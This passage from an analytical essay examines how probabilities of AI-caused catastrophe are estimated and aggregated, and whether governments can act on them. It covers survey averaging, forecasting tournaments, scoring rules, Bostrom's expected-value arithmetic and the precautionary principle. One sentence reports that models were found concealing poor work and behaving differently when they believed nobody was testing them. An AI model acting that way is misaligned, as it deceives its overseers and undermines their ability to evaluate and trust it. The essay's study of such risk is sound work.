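Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence, dropped the 2070 deadline, and excluded disasters that people had ordered an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. When Bates asked for the overall chance directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

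Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low. If any step has a 1% chance, the total cannot be more than 1%, even if every other step has a 100% chance.

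The headline figure depends on the choice of average. Bates converted each of the *n* results into odds, took the geometric mean (the *n*th root of their product), and converted it back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.6%.

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand dams. Half have a 20% chance of bursting this year and half have a 0.2% chance, but nobody can tell which are which. The ordinary average of these probabilities is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 2.2%. If the insurer relied on the geometric figure, it would expect to pay for 22 burst dams but would have to pay for about 101.

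If the simulated results represent different ways the world might be, their ordinary average gives the chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to combine several people's guesses about one question, and its supporters say it has done better in tests of pooled forecasts. Bates's 5,000 results are hard to interpret in either way. They reflect disagreement among 42 people, not different possible worlds, and most of them don't represent any one person's opinion because the computer produced them by combining answers from different respondents.

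Mixing different respondents' answers also lowers the average, because someone who gives a high probability at one step often gives a high probability at the next. Suppose one person answers 90% at every step and another answers 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and almost zero, for an average of about 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average falls to about 3%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. The same survey can therefore give an estimate as low as 1.6% or as high as 17.3%, depending on which average the analyst uses and whether they keep each respondent's answers together. Most readers of the headline would not notice either choice.

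Bates also recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and that advice is sensible whichever average one prefers.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

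Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

Applying the multiplication rule to each term gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert's report provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Readers have to estimate for themselves how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how likely catastrophe would be in that case.

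Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if its background theory and its model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Serious scientists have failed at each. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

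Their main example is reassuring on its face. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million. The risk is a thousand times what the report says, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

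Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State needed about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

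The formula also applies to arguments that a runaway superintelligence is impossible. If such an argument is sound, the risk is zero. But a reader who thinks it has a 90% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it weren't, should put the overall risk at 1%.

Now take an alarming argument, such as the one behind Soares's 77%. Suppose a minister thinks it is as likely to be sound as not, and would put the risk at 3% if it failed. Then

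P(X) = 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.40.

If the minister gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, the answer is still about 10%.

In each case, doubt about the argument moves the answer towards P(X | not A), which is roughly what one would believe without the argument. The two can differ because finding a flaw can itself be evidence about X. If the best argument anyone had made for a danger turned out to be flawed, that might be a reason to worry less than one did before hearing it.

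Doubts about an argument can raise a reader's estimate of the risk as well as lower it. A reader who would have put the risk at 20% without Carlsmith's argument, and who then accepts his 5%, should move back towards 20% on learning that the argument is unreliable. Someone who calls the argument very speculative has given a reason to rely less on the 5%, but hasn't yet said what estimate should replace it.

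Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong matters most when the stated probability is tiny. A one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 5%. But arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than those in published physics, so their chance of error may be a tenth or a half, which is large enough to matter for moderate estimates too.

Ord and colleagues argue that fallible arguments can still reassure us, especially when there are two independent ones. If two independent arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

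Independent arguments about superintelligence are harder to find. Many of the warnings rely on instrumental convergence, so a mistake in that idea would weaken all of them, and the people who give these warnings often know one another. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are mainly people who already worry about it. He also senses that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out to be wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose his six probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% estimate for the same reasons is counting them twice.

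## Whether probabilities of unprecedented events can guide governments

Carlsmith's 40%, Soares's 95% and the answers to Bates's survey were all personal judgements, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Some critics think governments should not rely on such numbers at all, however carefully people multiply or average them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to them, which it can do only if the forecaster can explain it. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics forecasting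 the risk or to companies using the forecasts.

This argument raises three separate questions: whether a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) about an unprecedented event is meaningful, whether it is accurate, and whether it can justify coercing people who reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such credences are meaningful, but they deny that credences about extinction from AI are reliable, and they think unreliable credences cannot justify coercion.

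### Three ways to defend a number

They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by appealing to their own judgement.

Estimating the probability of an event by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set. Choosing the set is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

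Deducing a probability requires a theory that people can trust. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their size increases. They have also used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

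Even plentiful data may not help much with extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover death tolls across only about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

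Forecasters have only judgement to go on when they estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say forecasters have no special knowledge or evidence that makes their hunches better than anyone else's.

This objection was easier to make in 2024. Researchers have since found models concealing poor work and behaving differently when they believe nobody is testing them, so people who have studied those experiments are better informed about some of Carlsmith's premises. But the experiments don't show how often such behaviour leads to a takeover, so the objection still applies to any precise figure for extinction.

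### What a number for a single event means

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has often defended giving probabilities to events that will happen at most once. His examples in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* include Joe Biden winning the 2024 election, people landing on Mars before 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century. Critics usually object that a probability describes outcomes from some well-behaved distribution, and that these events don't come from one.

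The objection fails if a probability can describe how strongly someone believes something, given the information they have. If you know that a coin is bent but not which way, you should give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, just as you would with a fair coin, and accept the same bets. But new evidence would change your estimate more for the bent coin. After ten heads in a row, you would still put the chance of heads at about 50% for the fair coin, but much higher for the bent one.

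Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Alexander on this in principle. They add that two forecasts of the same probability can have different implications for policy, because one may rest on better evidence or reasonable people may disagree less about it.

Alexander has also argued that a made-up number can be better than none. In titotal's illustration, someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so their guess adds some information. But titotal notes that common sense limits that guess to a range of about five orders of magnitude. A guess at the probability of extinction has no such lower limit and can be wrong by far more.

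Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. When a former intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's own word "negligible" is just as vague. They answered that people also interpret numbers differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

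Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand and the second's to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%.

The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what they said at the start. This inconsistency helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make them "more worried".

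She also compares forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine with commentary from the time. In December 2021 *Foreign Policy* published an article saying Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and on February 9, 2022 Al Jazeera published one saying it would not. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Readers could see the danger growing in the forecasts even as articles contradicted one another. But this question was settled within three months, and forecasters could draw on earlier wars and reports of troop movements.

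### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most serious attempt to estimate extinction risk well was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the best-executed exercise of its kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats its results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but warns that they may be wrong.

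Some of its organisers had been more cautious. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other relevant subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, who debated and forecast again. Because forecasters could not be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers paid them for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

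The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the 5th percentile across both groups as about one in a million and the 95th as 37%.

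Months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

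The Forecasting Research Institute then studied a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander noticed a pattern in the original results that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where they had clear past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. They disagreed about events without precedent, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and catastrophes caused by AI. After reading the results, Alexander reluctantly lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction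 by AI from 33% to 20–25%.

Some of the disagreement may be due to the tournament itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said he met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that 59 questions were too many to discuss properly. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out.

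The wording of a question can matter even more. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Superforecasters might be less easily swayed because they are more used to small probabilities, but nobody ran the same comparison on them.

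### What has happened to the forecasts since

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament participants' accuracy, 38 of the 172 forecasts had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

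Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who used the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures, because trained forecasters had beaten subject experts in earlier research. These results give little support to that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts did improve accuracy.

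Researchers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, partly for this reason. So far, however, the institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. This is only weak evidence that no connection exists, because there were few questions and many had nothing to do with AI. A better test will come in 2030, when more questions close. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

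The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction by as much. When the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of that risk rose only to 1%. Most of their optimism was about what would happen after it arrived.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

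| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cannot show whether opinion has changed since 2022, because they come from different people and concern a less extreme outcome than extinction. But they do separate how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it will be if it does, two judgements that a single estimate combines. Officials can check predictions about the speed of improvement as the years pass, and forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little progress.

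### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we could not learn from any track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always states the true probability of an event. A second forecaster, G, gives the same probabilities as F but never goes below 1%. If an event has a one in a million chance, G will say 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

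Two common rules for scoring forecasts are the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities of the events F and G forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we would need about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

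Call G's lower limit ε, so that ε = 0.01. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule.
3. Over all events, the advantage is therefore roughly ε² or ε³, which is one in 10,000 or one in a million.
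4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which has to be smaller than F's advantage before anyone can see it.
5. So N has to be at least about 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule, which is 100 million, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule, which is a trillion.

The arithmetic is right to within a factor of about twenty, but it depends heavily on the assumption that F and G are forecasting different events. Nearly all the luck in the fourth step comes from one of them getting more predictable questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. F would then need only about 100,000 to 150,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, fewer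 than 1,500 would be enough.

Someone who calls one-in-a-million events 1% likely can be even easier to catch. If they give 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, they have probably been exaggerating, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if the estimates were accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But testing for it would require forecasts of hundreds of rare events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as dam failures or large earthquakes, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. The main obstacle is the lack of a reference class, which better scoring can't fix.

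They also think scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, while exaggerating a tiny risk adds almost no penalty. So someone unsure of the right figure has a reason to choose one near the top of their range. A forecaster who thinks 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%, though their middle estimate is 0.1%. But this isn't necessarily a bias, since the ordinary average was also the right figure for the insurer with a thousand dams.

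Their other, more serious worry is that people who already believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who fear it most are more likely to join the groups that get surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. As a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out, sceptics are unlikely to attend such an event. The median therefore mostly reflects who attended, which a minister given only the 25% figure would not know.

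### Coercing people who reject the number

A probability estimate can be meaningful, and even accurate, without giving a government the right to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. Companies and users who would lose from the ban could ask why they should accept the loss, and citing a panel's median estimate of 3% would be a weak answer if the panel couldn't explain that figure.

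However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy to favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Hickman similarly asked how much restrictions would increase the risk.

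They partly answer this by saying that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they themselves don't have to show that the risk is low. They would be just as critical of low estimates used to justify coercion. This argument supports the claim that nobody has yet justified a restriction, but not the claim that restrictions would backfire, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation and needs its own evidence.

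The principle also leaves out the people who would bear the risk. A company that trains a superintelligence because it thinks the danger is tiny puts everyone else at risk on the basis of a controversial belief, and they can reasonably reject that belief too. The company isn't the state, so the principle doesn't directly forbid this. But a government that leaves the company alone has still decided whose estimate will prevail. Governments usually require the operator of a nuclear reactor to show that it is safe, rather than requiring the neighbours to prove that it will melt down.

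Another reader of the essay asked what policymakers should do if a large share of national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in 2025 at around 5%. It would be foolish to ignore the specialists just because nuclear war lacks a good reference class. But a sensible government wouldn't impose rationing based on the 5% alone. It would ask the specialists what they had seen and what would change their minds, and then defend its decision by citing their reasons.

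Such reasons are easier to give for some AI forecasts than for others. The institute's 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters expected such an event to come mostly from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, both of which already happen often enough to study. A regulator could use this forecast to defend safety rules for power grids, even to someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy, but not to defend a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

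Governments also need to know what a forecast assumes they will do. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. If governments took those low estimates as a reason to do nothing, one of the reasons for the estimates would no longer hold.

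## From a possible catastrophe to a reason to act

Even with an accurate probability, a government needs a decision rule to choose a policy. Two ministers who both put the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 5% may want different policies if one maximises expected value and the other picks the policy with the least bad worst case.

### One millionth of one percentage point

Maximising expected value gives enormous weight to extinction if future people count. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calculated how much. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

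10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that amount is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

Bostrom considered this figure conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. If those are possible, he thought there could be at least 10⁵² future lives. He gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right and considered an even smaller reduction in risk, a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He said this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But his assumptions give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, so his figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which should make an official wary of using such a calculation to compare real policies.

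The result is much more sensitive to two of its assumptions. Bostrom values a life equally whether or not the person already exists. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Someone who holds this view and counts only the eight billion people now alive would value the same reduction in risk at about 80 lives.

Bostrom also needs humanity to survive for a very long time after the present danger has passed. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog shows what happens if the danger continues. Let v be the value of this century, r the risk of catastrophe in every century, and f the fraction by which we reduce this century's risk. The benefit is then

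f × v / r.

This formula fits a world that steadily improves, with each century worth v more than the one before. If r is 20%, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only five times v. On Bostrom's planet of a billion people, v is a billion lives, and his tiny reduction in risk is worth 250 lives. The more dangerous the coming centuries are, the less it helps to survive this one, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

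Bostrom's figure therefore holds only if the risk falls to almost nothing once we get through the present. That could happen if, for example, a friendly superintelligence protected humanity permanently, but this is another speculative premise, and a reader who sees only the 100 million would not know that the figure depends on it.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of an eternity in heaven, however small, is worth more than the pleasures they give up for it. One flaw, as *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, is that many religions promise eternal bliss. The wager gives us no way to choose among them, and a jealous god might punish us for choosing wrongly.

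Dishonest people can also exploit expected-value reasoning, as Bostrom himself illustrated in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to bring him a huge reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make up for Pascal's doubts. Similarly, however unlikely a finance ministry thinks it is that a programme will prevent extinction, a lobbyist could reply that 10⁵² lives are at stake.

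Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, argue that we should follow expected value even here. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The gamble seems better. It also seems worth accepting 99% of that chance to save 100,000. After 2,000 such exchanges, you have about one chance in 500 million of saving an unimaginable number of people. If each exchange was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say either that at some point a slightly lower probability outweighs saving ten times as many people, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

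Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold also causes problems. Suppose a million factory owners each add one in ten million to the chance of a disaster. Each could dismiss their own contribution as negligible, but together they create a risk of nearly 10%.

These arguments are hard to refute, but they take the probabilities as given. In practice, nobody can tell whether a government programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million or raise it by the same amount. Bostrom himself says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk by enough to matter more than the lives themselves, but that it could either raise or lower the risk. An official who applied this reasoning literally would have to guess how the survivors of a famine would affect the chance of human extinction over the next billion years before sending food.

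In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might come to see Bostrom's claim as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". He imagined the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Multiplying that chance by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected loss of ten billion lives, far more than the population of Germany, so the president might conclude that it was worth killing everyone in the country.

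A defender of expected value can reply that the attack might start a wider nuclear war, and so raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. That is probably right, but then the case against killing the Germans depends entirely on an estimate about nuclear escalation. Most people think the president has a simpler reason not to kill them.

Bostrom doesn't tell anyone to take his arithmetic that far. The rule he draws from it, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole and says there are clearly other moral ends. Häggström worries that politicians will remember the number without the qualification.

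### When the probability is not tiny

Most advocates of action on superintelligence rely on probabilities far higher than one in 100 million. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Carlsmith later put the risk from AI alone above 10%, and Soares put it at 77%.

At these levels of risk, the case for acting does not depend on counting future generations. If the risk of extinction is 5% and a treaty would halve it, the treaty would save an expected 200 million of the people alive today. Roache defended this kind of ordinary cost-benefit reasoning against Nordmann. It is open to ordinary objections, such as that the 5% may be wrong or the treaty may not work.

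Scott Alexander argued on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that a sceptic would need a great deal of confidence to call the probability tiny. To justify putting the chance of superintelligence in the next century at one in a million, you would have to be able to make a million similar predictions about technology and be wrong at most once. Written out, those predictions would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. Experts have a poor record with such predictions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear power.

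This is a good reason to be less sure that nobody will build a superintelligence. It is less effective against someone who expects one but thinks it very unlikely to kill everyone, because that person is making a different prediction.

Tiny probabilities come up again when we ask what one person can do. Even if the total risk is 20%, a $100 donation to a safety institute has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe. A law that covers every leading AI company might change the risk by a percentage point. Pascal's mugging is therefore a better objection to some appeals for donations than to an argument for legislation in the United States or China. A ban in a small country that does little AI research would, like the donation, have almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe.

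Expected value doesn't always favour caution, because a superintelligence might save lives as well as end them. Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to build one depends on how many lives it might save or end.

### Opposite catastrophes

Precaution appeals to people who don't trust any of these numbers. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in the United States. They said that people *should* take precautions against threats to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes.

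Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a government can comply with the Rio wording by doing nothing, as long as it doesn't use scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The Wingspread wording requires action but doesn't specify who should pay, how much precaution is enough, or what counts as a threat.

Turner and Hartzell build on a 2002 analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The damage condition is the kind of harm at issue, the knowledge condition is how much we must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is what to do about it. Manson then tested a version he called the catastrophe principle. Its damage condition is a catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is only that, for all we know, the activity might cause one.

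His objection is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, applied to the principle. For all we know, the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. A superintelligence might kill everyone, so under the principle, we should ban it. But a ban might leave us without the only technology that could have stopped an engineered plague, so under the principle, we also should not ban it. Since the principle supports both policies, it gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

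The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about strong versions of the principle. His best-known example, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle*, is that a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more fossil fuel, which has its own dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, defenders reply that Sunstein was attacking a straw man. They argue that few people want precautions against every conceivable risk, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal.

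That reply is fair, but it requires evidence that the dangers are unequal. Turner and Hartzell noticed that if a principle requires hardly any evidence, opposite catastrophes cancel out, but if it requires a lot, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle course in 2006. He started with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Used everywhere, maximin is much too timid. Suppose one option will turn out to be worth 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner therefore adapted some conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and recommended maximin only when:

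- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

He thought buying insurance often fits this pattern, since most people care more about not being ruined by a fire than about what else they could have bought with the premium.

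Superintelligence fits some of the conditions well. Extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. The probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, so an advocate can't use Gardiner's argument and also insist that the risk is 77%. Anyone confident in that figure should argue from expected value instead. Whether the danger is realistic depends on the evidence about unintended goals, which has become stronger but still doesn't extend to a takeover.

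The condition about gains causes the most disagreement. A healthy person with a comfortable life may not care much about what a superintelligence could add to it, but a person dying of a disease that it might cure will care a great deal. The encyclopedia attributes to Aldred the response that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for the risk of them. Many people would say this about extinction, but people also accept a small risk of death for a modest pleasure when they drive to a party. A minister should probably ask citizens how much they care about the possible gains before claiming that they care little.

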